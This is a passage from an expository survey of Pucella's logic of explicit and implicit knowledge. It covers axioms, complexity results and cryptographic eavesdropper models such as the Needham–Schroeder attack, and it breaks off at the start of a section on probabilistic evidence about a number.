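Pucella's language has only "not" and "and" as basic connectives. "φ or ψ" is an abbreviation of "not both not φ and not ψ", and "if φ then ψ" is an abbreviation of "not φ, or ψ". Such abbreviations are standard and cause no problem for K, because the short and long versions are true in the same states. But the agent's rules work on terms, and both versions have the same term, so an agent cannot explicitly know "φ or ψ" without explicitly knowing "not both not φ and not ψ". As Pucella points out, this seems to defeat the purpose of explicit knowledge, which is meant to allow for people who miss such equivalences.

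The abbreviations can also make an agent weaker than the modeller intended. Written out in full, "if there is a hen, there is a dog" becomes not(and(not(not(hen)), not(dog))). Suppose that Zoe has derived this and "hen", and that the modeller gives her modus ponens in its obvious form:

> x, not(and(x, not(y))) ▷ y

For the rule to fit the conditional, x has to be not(not(hen)), but Zoe only has "hen". She cannot derive "dog" until she also has a rule that adds a double negation. Pucella's sample rules for propositional reasoning, which are incomplete but very fast to apply, include such a rule.

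The remedy is to give "or" and "if … then" their own operations, so each has its own term and needs its own rules. Pucella leaves these operations out for simplicity, but adding them changes nothing else in the logic.

### Where the base sentences come from

Konolige's agents start from a list of base sentences, which the modeller can choose freely. In Pucella's logic, the premises are the agent's observations, which also determine which states it can distinguish. So, unlike in Konolige's model, the modeller cannot give Zoe a premise in w1 that she lacks in w2 without also making her able to tell w1 from w2. One version of Pucella's logic also forbids rules whose conclusion has the form ob(t), so that an agent cannot deduce a new observation.

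A base sentence such as "If there is a hen, there is a dog" is harder to represent, because Zoe does not hear it from the yard. It can be a rule with no premises, which makes it available to her in every state. It can also be something she has observed, for example because a neighbour told her, and then it belongs to O only in the states where the neighbour has spoken. If the neighbour says this only when it is true, she also knows it implicitly in those states, and when she hears clucking there, she implicitly knows that there is a dog.

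Pucella remarks that the model agrees with theories on which all knowledge ultimately comes from observation. This is true of the premises, but a rule such as hen ▷ dog also carries information about the yard, and the modeller chooses the rules as freely as in Konolige's model. The rules are also the same in every state, whereas the 1994 model let an agent have different algorithms at different times. Konolige's algebra student therefore cannot acquire her missing rule when somebody teaches it to her. The modeller has to give her the rule from the start and include the lesson among its premises, so that she can use it only in states where she has observed the lesson.

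## Axioms and complexity of the combined logic

Pucella also worked out which laws of explicit knowledge hold for every agent, how to derive the remaining laws for a particular agent from that agent's rules, and how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a formula of the logic can be true.

### Sound and complete axioms

An axiom system consists of axioms, which are the formulas it starts from, and rules of inference for deriving further formulas. A formula is provable if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps, and valid if it is true in every state of every model under consideration. The system is sound if every provable formula is valid, and complete if every valid formula is provable.

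In the doctoral thesis *Reasoning about Resource-Bounded Knowledge*, which contains an earlier version of the logic, Pucella (2004) notes that any logic has a trivial system of this kind, in which every valid formula is an axiom. Such a system doesn't explain why anything is valid, so logicians look for one with a short description. The rules of inference here belong to the logician who reasons about the agent. The logician can use all of classical logic, even if the agent's own rules (written with ▷) are very weak.

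The system for the combined logic includes every tautology of propositional logic, and the rule that takes φ and φ → ψ to ψ. It also includes the five S5 principles for K: distribution (K1), generalisation (K2), truth (K3), positive introspection (K4) and negative introspection (K5). Three new axioms link K, X and Ob:

| Axiom | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| X1: Xφ → KXφ | An agent that explicitly knows φ implicitly knows that it does | In every state the agent cannot distinguish from this one, it has the same premises and rules, so it can make the same derivations |
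| X2: Ob(p) → XOb(p) | An agent explicitly knows that it has made each of its observations | ob(p) is one of its premises, and a premise on its own counts as a derivation |
| X3: Ob(p) → KOb(p) | An agent implicitly knows that it has made each of its observations | Indistinguishable states contain the same observations |

X1 also holds in the 1994 model, where it is the only law needed for X if the algorithms are arbitrary. X2 can fail there, because an algorithm may output "?" even about the agent's own data. X2 doesn't imply that the agent explicitly knows p itself. If Zoe hears the hen but has no rules, X(Ob(hen)) is true but X(hen) is false.

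X3 does not follow from X1 and X2. From Ob(p), X2 gives XOb(p), and X1 then gives KXOb(p), but getting from there to KOb(p) requires XOb(p) → Ob(p). That implication fails for an agent with a rule that concludes ob(p) when it has not observed p. The thesis forbade such rules, so two axioms about X were enough, but the 2006 version allows them and needs X3 as well.

The other law of self-knowledge from the 1994 model, ¬Xφ → K¬Xφ, is not a separate axiom because Pucella proves it from X1 in six lines:

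| Step | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Xφ → ¬KXφ | K3 says that KXφ → Xφ; reverse it |
| 2 | ¬KXφ → K¬KXφ | K5 |
| 3 | ¬KXφ → ¬Xφ | X1, reversed |
| 4 | K(¬KXφ → ¬Xφ) | 3, by K2 |
| 5 | ¬KXφ → K¬Xφ | 2 and 4, by K1 |
| 6 | ¬Xφ → K¬Xφ | 1 and 5 |

The same proof with Ob(p) in place of Xφ, and X3 in place of X1, shows that an agent implicitly knows which observations it has not made. In the smoke alarm example, the agent in the silent state therefore implicitly knows that it has not heard an alarm. No axiom gives it explicit knowledge of this.

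This system is sound and complete for the class of all models, whatever rules the agents have (Theorem 4.1). To prove completeness, Pucella takes any formula that the axioms do not contradict and builds a model where it is true. The agent in that model has one rule without premises for each sentence the formula requires it to know explicitly. It derives each of these sentences in a single step, and otherwise derives only its observations. The same method gives counterexamples to most laws one might propose for X. For example, X(φ ∧ ψ) → Xφ fails for an agent whose only rule is ▷ and(hen, dog).

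### Turning an agent's rules into axioms

If we know an agent's rules, we can add an axiom for each of them. A rule t₁, …, tₙ ▷ t becomes (Xt₁ ∧ … ∧ Xtₙ) → Xt. For example, the eavesdropper's decryption rule

> has(inv(y)), has(encr(x, y)) ▷ has(x)

becomes

> (X(has(inv(y))) ∧ X(has(encr(x, y)))) → X(has(x))

If Eve explicitly knows that she has a ciphertext and the key that opens it, she explicitly knows that she has the contents. There is one such axiom for each choice of message x and key y.

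The translation also turns the operations on terms back into the symbols of the logic. The rule and(x, y) ▷ x becomes X(φ ∧ ψ) → Xφ, and x ▷ xknow(x) becomes Xφ → XXφ, which is positive introspection for explicit knowledge.

With these axioms, every derivation that the agent can make becomes a proof that the logician can write. Take state s2, where Eve has received both ciphertexts and the key inv(k₂). X2 takes us from Ob(recv(inv(k₂))) to XOb(recv(inv(k₂))). Her rule ob(x) ▷ x, as an axiom, gives X(recv(inv(k₂))), and her rule for received messages gives X(has(inv(k₂))). If we continue in the same way through the rest of her derivation, we obtain a proof of

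> (Ob(recv(encr(m, k₁))) ∧ Ob(recv(encr(inv(k₁), k₂))) ∧ Ob(recv(inv(k₂)))) → X(has(m))

This holds in any state of any model in which Eve has these rules.

### Proving that an agent cannot deduce something

Security analysts usually want to show that Eve cannot get the message. The axioms don't help with this, even if we include one for each of her rules.

Suppose that Zoe's only rule is ob(x) ▷ x. Her observations are all simple facts, like "hen", so she can never derive not(hen). The formula ¬X(¬hen) is therefore valid in the class of models where the agent has exactly this rule. The axioms can't prove it, because they are also true of an agent who has the additional rule ob(quiet) ▷ not(hen), and the formula is false of her when she observes quiet, since she then explicitly knows that there is no hen.

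The argument also works for Eve in state s1, where she lacks the key inv(k₂). Giving an agent another rule doesn't change what it observes or which states it can distinguish. So whatever Eve has intercepted, an eavesdropper with the same observations and one extra rule could derive has(m), and all the axioms would still be true of that eavesdropper. We therefore can't prove ¬X(has(m)), the formula that defines confidentiality, from the axioms and a description of what Eve has intercepted. The axioms for her rules cover only what she can deduce.

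Pucella gives two ways to restore completeness. The first enlarges the class of models to include every agent that has at least the given rules. Theorem 4.2 shows that the system is sound and complete for this class, where ¬X(¬hen) is no longer valid and so doesn't need a proof.

Theorem 4.3 covers only agents with exactly the given rules, and it restricts the formulas. Every X that is not inside another X must be positive, meaning that it lies within an even number of negations. Such a formula is valid for these agents exactly when it is provable. An extra rule can turn Xψ from false to true but never from true to false, so extra rules can't make a true formula of this kind false. If the formula is valid for agents with exactly the given rules, it is therefore also valid for agents with more, and by Theorem 4.2 it is provable. Pucella credits Halpern with suggesting Theorem 4.3 and with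 finding problems in an earlier statement of Theorem 4.2.

The restriction applies once "if φ then ψ" is written as "not both φ and not ψ", which puts φ inside one negation and ψ inside two. The formula about Eve's three messages qualifies because its only X is in the "then" part. More generally, whenever Eve can deduce something from a finite list of observations, the matching formula is provable. ¬X(has(m)) does not qualify, and neither does XOb(p) → Ob(p). The latter is true of Eve, because none of her rules lets her deduce that she has observed something, but it is not provable.

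To show that Eve lacks a secret, an analyst can instead run her rules in each state of a finite model and check whether they ever produce the secret. According to Pucella's thesis, checking whether a formula is true in a given state takes time polynomial in the length of the formula, the number of states and the running time of the agent's algorithm.

### How hard it is to decide whether a formula can be true

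A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of some model. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a test for satisfiability is also a test for validity. This test also covers formulas like ¬X(¬hen), which the axioms miss.

A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed proof of any "yes" answer in time polynomial in the length of the question, and every other problem with this property reduces to it. The standard example is satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic, which no known method solves in polynomial time in every case.

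Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that satisfiability for S5 with one agent is NP-complete too. With several agents, it is harder. If a formula of S5 is satisfiable, it is true in some model that has no more worlds than the formula has symbols. Roughly, the model needs the actual world and, for each thing the agent must not know, one world where it is false. A computer can check such a small model as proof that the formula is satisfiable.

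Theorem 5.1 states that adding X and Ob leaves the problem NP-complete. Pucella proves this by replacing each Xψ and each Ob(p) with a new simple sentence, adding conditions that correspond to X1, X2 and X3, and applying Ladner's result. Any model this yields still needs an agent whose rules produce the right explicit knowledge. To supply one, Pucella adds an extra observation to each state as a label and gives the agent rules that derive each sentence it should know directly from that label.

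So X adds nothing to the worst-case complexity, partly because an unconstrained X has almost no laws, and the satisfiability test never has to work out what a particular reasoner would conclude. Other additions also add little complexity. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) proves the same complexity for a single-agent logic of knowing how to bring something about, also using Ladner's theorem.

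The problem is different if the agent's rules are fixed in advance. Theorem 5.2 says that satisfiability is then at least NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, because formulas without X already include all of propositional logic. It can be much harder than that. Consider the formula

> Ob(p₁) ∧ … ∧ Ob(pₙ) ∧ ¬Xφ

This is satisfiable exactly when the agent cannot derive φ from p₁, …, pₙ. Any test for satisfiability therefore also decides what the agent can derive, which may be very difficult. Baskar, Ramanujam and Suresh (2010) proved, in *A DEXPTIME-complete Dolev-Yao theory with distributive encryption*, that deciding what an eavesdropper can derive takes exponential time in the worst case when encrypting a combination of two messages gives the same result as combining their encryptions. This property models blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing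 its contents.

### When fixed rules add no cost

Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which satisfiability for a fixed set of rules is still NP-complete. It must be possible to decide in nondeterministic polynomial time whether a derivation exists, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that one exists. The number of observations in any state must also be at most polynomial in the length of the formula. Pucella argues that one can then guess a small model and which sentences the agent derives in it, and check the guesses.

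Without some bound on observations, satisfiability would be undecidable. Suppose an agent's rules lead from a complete record of a computer program's run, ending when the program stops, to the conclusion "this program stops". Checking such a record is easy. But "the agent explicitly knows that this program stops" is satisfiable exactly when the program does stop, because only then does such a record exist, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program. The bound must apply to the total length of the observations, since a single observation could contain the whole record. The proof assumes such a bound, although the definition limits only the number of observations.

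The condition on derivations is also too weak, unless a widely held conjecture is false. A quick check can confirm that a derivation exists, but the formula may also require that the agent does not know something, which means checking that no derivation exists. For example, an agent could have a rule ▷ satisfiable(f) for each satisfiable formula f of propositional logic. This meets the condition, because it is easy to check whether a proposed assignment of truth values makes f true. But "the agent does not explicitly know that f is satisfiable" can be true only if f is a contradiction. If the theorem were correct as stated, every contradiction would have a short, quickly checkable proof that it is one, and the conjecture is that some do not.

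The theorem holds if a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a derivation exists, because it can then check both yes and no answers. The 2004 thesis required this but set no bound on the observations.

### Local rules

Local deductive systems meet the stricter condition. A set of rules is local if, whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, there is a derivation that uses only terms in the premises, the conclusion or the rules themselves. Givan and McAllester, in *Polynomial-time Computation via Local Inference Relations*, explain why this makes derivability easy to decide. Only a limited number of facts can be formed from these terms, so a computer can apply the rules repeatedly, adding every such fact that follows, until a pass adds nothing new. Each pass takes polynomial time, and the number of passes is at most the number of possible facts.

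Eve's four rules only take messages apart, so everything she derives is about some part of a message that she has received. In s2 her three messages have seven different parts, counting the messages themselves: m, k₁, k₂, inv(k₁), inv(k₂) and the two ciphertexts. A computer therefore needs to consider only fourteen facts, namely recv(x) and has(x) for each part x. It finds eight of them:

| Pass | New facts |
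|---|---|
| 1 | Eve has received each of the three messages |
| 2 | She has each of the three messages |
| 3 | She has inv(k₁) |
| 4 | She has m |
| 5 | None |

In s1, the third pass adds nothing new. Because the rules are local, this shows that Eve cannot derive has(m), so her algorithm outputs "?".

Rules for building messages are harder to handle. Pucella also describes an eavesdropper who can encrypt any message she can construct with any key she can construct. She could encrypt m, then encrypt the result, and so on forever, so a program that listed everything she can construct would never finish. But a program can decide whether she can construct one particular message by checking whether she already has it or can construct its parts. For example, if she has received encr(m, k₁), inv(k₁) and k₂, she can construct encr(m, k₂), because she can get m by decryption and already has k₂.

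Satisfiability is NP-complete for any local system if the observations are bounded as before (Theorem 5.4). A local system stays local when the modeller adds the sample rules for propositional reasoning.

Givan and McAllester prove that no procedure can decide whether a set of rules is local in every case, though they implemented one that recognises many local sets. *A Proof Theoretic Analysis of Intruder Theories* notes that proving locality for eavesdropper rules usually takes significant effort, and avoids that work by reformulating the rules so that locality is immediate.

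Local rules can still express many properties. Givan and McAllester show that for any property of terms that a computer can test in polynomial time, some local set of rules derives it for exactly the terms that have it. Since 2002 we have had a polynomial-time test for whether a number is composite. So some local set of rules would let an agent who reads 8051 derive that it is composite, but would never let the agent derive that a prime is composite.

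## Why reasoning about other agents needs both kinds of knowledge

Suppose that Alice sends Bob a secret over a line that Eve may be tapping. Alice cannot see what Eve has intercepted, so she wants the secret to be safe in every situation compatible with her own observations. That is, Alice should implicitly know that Eve cannot explicitly know the secret. Pucella uses a requirement of this kind to explain why one logic should have both operators.

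### Several agents in one state

With several agents, a state is a list (e, O₁, …, Oₙ) containing one set of observations for each agent, and each agent has its own rules. The operators now carry the agent's name, as in Kₐ for Alice and Xₑ for Eve:

Kₐφ is true in a state when φ is true in every state where Alice has the same observations, whatever the other agents have observed. Xₐφ is true in a state when Alice's rules derive the term for φ from her observations.

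Terms also carry agents' names. For example, xknowₑ(t) stands for "Eve explicitly knows t", so Alice's rules can deal with Eve's knowledge. The axioms for one agent carry over once each operator is labeled with an agent's name, and Pucella proves that they are still sound and complete.

### What Alice can rely on

Alice has sent the secret m as encr(m, k₁), and Bob has the key inv(k₁) that opens it. As before, has(m) means that m is part of something Eve has intercepted. Alice has the same observations in these three states:

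| State | What Eve has intercepted | Xₑ(has(m)) |
|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | false |
| b | encr(m, k₁) | false |
| c | encr(m, k₁) and inv(k₁) | true |

If the model contains only a and b, Eve cannot derive has(m) in either state, so Kₐ¬Xₑ(has(m)) is true in both, even though Alice doesn't know whether Eve has tapped the line. Adding a state c, in which Eve has stolen a laptop with Bob's key on it, makes the formula false in all three states, because Alice cannot tell c from a or b. Even in a, where Eve has intercepted nothing and the secret is safe, Alice does not know that it is safe.

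This is hard to express with K alone. According to *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026), standard epistemic logic usually represents a secret as something one agent knows and the others don't. But in b, Eve implicitly knows that she has m, because it is part of the ciphertext. By that definition m is no longer secret, even though she can't decrypt the ciphertext.

X alone doesn't work either. The formula ¬Xₑ(has(m)) is true in a whether or not the model contains c, so it does not reflect the danger that Alice faces. The formula Xₐ¬Xₑ(has(m)) depends on what Alice can derive, so it is false if the modeller gives her no rules about Eve, however safe the design is.

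If the secret were safe in every state, an analyst could check each state in turn and leave out Kₐ. Kₐ is useful when the secret is safe in only some states and Alice has to tell which. Suppose that Bob keeps his key on a chip that sends Alice an alarm whenever anyone copies it. Eve can still steal the key, but Alice's observations in c now differ from those in a and b, so Kₐ¬Xₑ(has(m)) is true in a and b and false in c.

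As with the smoke alarm, Alice cannot derive that the secret is safe unless the modeller records the silence as an observation. If the modeller leaves it out, the design still guarantees that Alice's observations rule out a theft (K), but a program that sends the next secret only when it has derived that the line is safe (X) would never send it.

### Missing states and unknown abilities

A guarantee stated with K is only as good as the modeller's list of possible states. The Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978 is a famous example. Two parties use public-key encryption to convince each other of their identities:

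1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice, because only she could have read his number. He relies on a statement of the same form as Alice's, that Eve cannot explicitly know the number. Halpern and Pucella recount that analysts had assumed that an attacker might control the whole network but that nobody would deliberately contact her. In 1995 Gavin Lowe dropped the second assumption. Suppose Eve is a registered user and Alice starts a session with her. Eve decrypts Alice's first message and sends its contents to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Eve can't read this reply, but she forwards it to Alice, who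 thinks it came from Eve and returns Bob's number encrypted with Eve's key. Eve can now finish the session with Bob in Alice's name.

Bob observes the same things he would observe in an honest session, so once the model includes this attack, he lacks the implicit knowledge he was relying on, even in honest sessions. Putting Bob's name in the second message fixes this, because Alice then notices that the reply comes from Bob rather than Eve, and stops. Eve's rules are the same before and after the fix, but she no longer reaches a state in which she has Bob's number.

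Alice may also be unsure what Eve can do. Halpern and colleagues remark that this is the main uncertainty in cryptography, since Alice may well know which messages Eve has seen but not whether Eve has an algorithm that breaks the code. Pucella's model cannot express this directly, because each agent has the same rules in every state. A modeller can work around this limitation by giving Eve a codebreaking rule that needs an extra premise, "I have the method", and including that premise among her observations in only some states.

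In the 1994 model, an agent's algorithm is part of its state, so two states can be identical except for Eve's algorithm. Halpern and Pucella propose using this to analyse a protocol against a whole class of attackers, such as all those limited to polynomial time. The model contains every run of the protocol against every attacker in the class. For Alice to implicitly know that her secret is safe, it must be safe from every attacker compatible with her observations.

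### Programs that test for knowledge

The two operators also give two ways to write a program whose actions depend on what an agent knows. Suppose Alice keeps sending Bob a message, in case some copies get lost, and should stop once she knows he has it. In what Halpern and colleagues call a knowledge-based program, "knows" means K. No computer can run such a program as it stands, because it includes no method for checking whether K holds. In an algorithmic program, "knows" means X, so Alice can compute the test.

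Designers usually have Bob send an acknowledgement and have Alice stop sending when she receives it. But suppose a third party, Carol, first sends Alice a message that Carol could have sent only if Bob already had Alice's. Alice then implicitly knows that Bob has her message. The knowledge-based program would stop here, but a typical real program doesn't check for such evidence and keeps sending until the acknowledgement arrives. Halpern and colleagues conclude that designers who say "once A knows that B has received the message" often mean algorithmic knowledge, based on a particular test.

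K is still useful to the designer, because it marks the earliest moment at which Alice can safely stop. Any program makes her do the same thing in all the states she cannot tell apart, so if she stops without implicitly knowing that Bob has the message, she also stops in some state where he does not. The designer can compare this moment with the moment X becomes true to see how much the simple test delays stopping. Here the delay leads to a few unnecessary copies. A rule that lets Alice draw the conclusion about Bob from Carol's message would prevent them, but it is worth adding only if stopping early matters.

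### Reconstructing another agent's deductions

Agents may also want to work out what others have deduced. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, call this simulative reasoning. Someone who sees dark clouds and hears thunder expects rain. If he knows that Mary sees and hears the same things, he can conclude that she expects rain too.

In their model, each agent has a belief machine that accepts new sentences and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it believes a given sentence. To simulate Mary, the observer takes a machine in its initial state, enters the beliefs he knows she has, and asks it about rain. If it answers "yes" to a sentence, he attributes that belief to her.

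The difficulty is that Mary has many other beliefs that he doesn't know about. Kaplan and Schubert prove that the method never attributes a belief wrongly if the machine meets three conditions:

- Entering a sentence that the machine already believes does not change its beliefs.
- Whatever set of beliefs the machine has, some finite list of sentences would produce the same set from the initial state, without the machine dropping a belief along the way.
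- The order of the sentences in such a list does not matter.

Mary's other beliefs can then add to the simulated conclusions but never remove any. A machine that assumes birds can fly until it learns of an exception will believe that Tweety flies after learning "Tweety is a bird". If Mary also knows that Tweety is a penguin, the simulation wrongly predicts that she believes Tweety flies. The condition on order excludes this machine because it drops nothing if it learns "penguin" before "bird", but has to drop its belief that Tweety flies if it learns them in the opposite order.

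Kaplan and Schubert also assume that all agents have functionally identical machines, so they differ only in what they have learned. Pucella's agents can have different rules, so a simulator needs a copy of the other agent's rules. To simulate Eve, Alice needs the rule obₑ(t) ▷ xknowₑ(obₑ(t)), which covers Eve's observations. For each of Eve's rules t₁, …, tₖ ▷ t, she also needs the rule

> xknowₑ(t₁), …, xknowₑ(tₖ) ▷ xknowₑ(t)

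Suppose that we are in state c, that the police have seized Eve's computer, and that Alice now explicitly knows which two messages Eve has intercepted. She can reason as follows:

| Step | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | obₑ(recv(encr(m, k₁))) | from the seized computer |
| 2 | xknowₑ(obₑ(recv(encr(m, k₁)))) | 1, by the rule for Eve's observations |
| 3 | xknowₑ(recv(encr(m, k₁))) | 2, by the copy of ob(x) ▷ x |
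| 4 | xknowₑ(has(encr(m, k₁))) | 3, by the copy of the rule for receiving |
| 5–8 | the same four steps for inv(k₁), ending with xknowₑ(has(inv(k₁))) | as in 1–4 |
| 9 | xknowₑ(has(m)) | 4 and 8, by the copy of the decryption rule |

So XₐXₑ(has(m)) is true, and Alice can act on it by warning Bob. If she lacked the copy of the decryption rule, or did not know that Eve had the key, she could not reach step 9. But Eve has the same rules in every state that Alice cannot rule out, so KₐXₑ(has(m)) is true whenever Eve has observed both messages in all of those states, even if Alice has never heard of decryption.

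By simulating Eve's reasoning, Alice can show that Eve is able to deduce the secret, but not that she is unable to. Eve may have observations or rules that Alice doesn't know about, and these can only add to what Eve derives, so Alice could underestimate her. The two chess programs in *Belief and Incompleteness* made the opposite mistake when both concluded that one of them knew whether White can force a win, which no computer could work out.

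### The cost of several agents

Deciding whether a formula of the combined logic can be true is NP-complete with one agent. Pucella shows that it is PSPACE-complete with two or more agents whose rules are unrestricted. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

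The increase occurs even without X. Halpern and Moses showed in 1992 that the logic of K alone is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents. With one agent, all the states that matter lie in a single group, so "she knows that she knows" involves no states outside it. With two agents, "Alice knows that Bob doesn't know whether she knows" can lead from one of Alice's groups into one of Bob's and then into another of Alice's. The number of states a formula requires can therefore grow exponentially with its length.

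Less is known about the complexity of satisfiability for several agents when the modeller fixes each agent's rules and a computer can quickly decide what follows from them. For one agent, the problem remains NP-complete if the observations are short enough. Pucella found no clear counterpart for several agents. The problem is PSPACE-hard and his upper bound is exponential time, which leaves a gap. The upper bound also requires the total length of the observations to be limited, because otherwise the problem is undecidable even for one agent.

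### Doing without K

Konolige's logic has no K, but its agents can reason about each other's beliefs and about the gaps in each other's reasoning, as his third wise man does. That is enough to predict what a program will answer from its stored sentences and rules. However, the logic doesn't represent the set of states that Alice cannot tell apart, so it can't express that her observations guarantee something she has not derived.

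Most tools for checking security protocols also do not use K. They add a predicate to ordinary logic for the messages an attacker can extract, which amounts to a simple form of X. Pucella describes one such approach, the Inductive Method. It uses rules to generate every possible sequence of messages, including those the attacker could send, and the analyst proves by induction on the length of the sequence that the attacker never sends the secret.

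This is easier than checking K, which requires comparing each execution with all the others that look the same to the agent, because the analyst can examine each execution by itself. If the secret is safe in every state, then by the principle of generalisation every agent implicitly knows that it is safe, so the analyst doesn't need to check K separately.

The loss matters when information leaks without being part of any message. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) finds that extracting messages works well for many protocols but is inadequate for indirect channels. Pucella gives the example of a bank computer that emails head office whenever someone transfers more than a million dollars into a certain account. Anyone who sees such an email go out can tell that the account holds at least a million, even if they can't read it. Eve couldn't deduce this with her four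 rules for taking messages apart. K includes it because the transfer has taken place in every state where the email has gone out.

### Doing without X

Much of the work on distributed systems uses only K, which is enough to prove that an agent cannot know something. If an agent's observations are reliable and its rules preserve truth, whatever it explicitly knows it also implicitly knows, so showing that K is false also shows that X is false. The impossibility proof for the two generals' problem therefore needs no assumptions about how well the generals reason.

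The same holds for some ways of keeping a secret. In the Russian Cards problem, Alice and Bob each draw three of seven cards and Eve gets the last. Alice and Bob want to learn each other's cards by announcements that Eve can hear. Suppose that Alice holds 1, 2 and 3, Bob holds 4, 5 and 6, and Eve holds 7. In the solution that Pucella describes, Alice announces that her hand is one of these:

> 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

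Bob looks for a hand that contains none of his own cards and finds only 123. Eve can rule out the three hands that contain 7, which leaves 123, 145, 246 and 356. Each card from 1 to 6 appears in exactly two of these, so she doesn't know whether Alice holds any of them. Bob then announces that Eve has card 7, from which Alice learns his hand and Eve learns nothing new. No amount of computing would help Eve, so adding X to the analysis would be pointless.

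With encryption, K is often true and the question is whether X is too. A modeller can still use K alone by blanking out the messages Eve cannot open. Then, if the model contains enough other ciphertexts, Kₐ¬Kₑ(has(m)) expresses the guarantee Alice wants. This is a workable alternative to the combined logic for attackers who can only take messages apart and use the keys they find.

But the blanks themselves depend on what Eve can decrypt, and they cover only the contents of encrypted messages. If Alice sends the number 8051 unencrypted, nothing is blanked out, and Eve implicitly knows its factors as soon as she sees it. Real ciphers depend on problems like factoring being hard. Pucella concludes in his survey that possible worlds are well suited to separating possible from impossible outcomes, but less suited to separating easy from difficult ones. He also thought, in 2013, that logics of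 resource-bounded knowledge were still too immature for that second task.

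## 2005 to 2007: algorithms that err, and whether the models differ in power

A sound knowledge algorithm never outputs a wrong "Yes", but many useful programs do. For example, the fastest practical tests of whether a large number is prime make random choices and are occasionally wrong. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), Halpern and Pucella extended the 1994 model to such programs and asked what an agent learns from a "Yes" that might be wrong.

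### Coin tosses inside the algorithm

In their simplest example, Bob has a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. He can't examine it, but he can toss it. When he asks his algorithm whether the coin is double-headed, it tosses the coin once and outputs "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails. It always outputs "Yes" if the coin is double-headed, and does so half the time if the coin is fair.

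This causes trouble for the definition of X, because the same algorithm can now output "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next with the same data. Halpern and Pucella solve this by adding the results of all the tosses to the description of the state. Those results fix the output, so Xφ is either true or false. The probability that Xφ is true is the total probability of the toss sequences that lead to "Yes".

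Bob does not know how the tosses will fall, so K ranges over all the toss sequences as well as all the states he cannot distinguish from the actual one. One of the 1994 laws of self-knowledge, Xφ → KXφ, therefore fails. If the toss lands heads, X(double-headed) is true, but Bob does not implicitly know this, because X(double-headed) would be false if the coin were fair and landed tails. Halpern and Pucella suggest reading Xφ as "the algorithm would output 'Yes' if it were run".

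A randomized algorithm can still be sound. Suppose that Eve, besides taking messages apart, guesses some keys at random. If a guess opens a message, she has the contents, so her "Yes" is correct. But if her messages use two of 2¹²⁸ possible keys and she makes a trillion guesses, the bound that Halpern and Pucella prove puts her chance of gaining anything by guessing below one in 10²⁵.

### Why a "Yes" is only evidence

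Bob's algorithm is not sound, so X(double-headed) does not imply K(double-headed). Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, show that a "Yes" from an algorithm that is rarely wrong need not even make the fact probable. Suppose Bob took his coin from a barrel containing a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, but there are a billion times as many fair coins, so the probability that Bob has the double-headed one is only about 0.1 per cent. If the barrel had held equal numbers of each, the probability would be over 99.9999 per cent.

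The tosses are the same in both cases, and the difference lies in the prior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the test. Often nobody knows the prior. Halpern and Pucella therefore measure the support that a "Yes" gives to φ without using one:

The weight of "Yes" as evidence for φ is a / (a + b), where a is the probability of "Yes" if φ is true and b is the probability of "Yes" if φ is false.

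For one toss, a is 1 and b is ½, so a "Yes" has weight 2/3 for "double-headed" and 1/3 for "fair". A "No" has weight 0 for "double-headed", because a double-headed coin never lands tails. After 20 heads, b is 1/1,048,576, and the weight for "double-headed" is 1,048,576/1,048,577.

The weights of the two hypotheses add up to 1, but they are not probabilities. A weight is an instruction for turning a prior probability p into a new one. If the weight is w, the new probability is

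> wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p))

The weight of 2/3 equals the probability that the coin is double-headed only if p was ½ to begin with.

### Reliable algorithms and decisions

An algorithm is **(α, β)-reliable** for φ if it outputs "Yes" with probability at least α in every state where φ is true and at most β in every state where φ is false. Bob's single toss is (1, ½)-reliable for "double-headed".

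The definition uses "at least" and "at most" because the chance of a "Yes" can vary from state to state. Halpern and Pucella describe a robot whose sensor reports the distance to a wall. The reading is correct half the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be one unit too short or one unit too long. When asked whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the robot's algorithm outputs "Yes" if the reading is 10 or less.

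| Actual distance | Wall within 10 units? | Chance of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | yes | 1 |
| 10 | yes | 3/4 |
| 11 | no | 1/4 |
| 12 or more | no | 0 |

The algorithm is (3/4, 1/4)-reliable. The weight of a "Yes" depends on which two distances we compare, and is lowest, at 3/4, for 10 against 11. In general, a "Yes" from an (α, β)-reliable algorithm has weight at least α/(α + β) if β is greater than 0. If β is 0, the weight is 1 and φ must be true. This result assumes that the algorithm always outputs "Yes" or "No" and that the agent's information does not already rule out φ.

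An agent that knows the prior can compute the new probability and act if it is high enough. An agent that doesn't know it can instead work out how low the prior could be before acting became a mistake. In the paper's example, the algorithm is (0.999, 0.001)-reliable. If the prior is at least 0.01, a "Yes" raises the probability of φ to at least 0.00999/(0.00999 + 0.00099), or about 0.91.

Halpern and Pucella have in mind programs that try to recognise intruders on a computer system. If one user in a hundred is an intruder, about nine in ten alarms from a program this reliable are correct. If only one in 100,000 is, about one alarm in a hundred is correct, and a system that locked out everyone it flagged would mostly lock out innocent people. So a "Yes" can guide a decision if the agent is willing to assume a high enough prior, and how high depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

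### Evidence about a number

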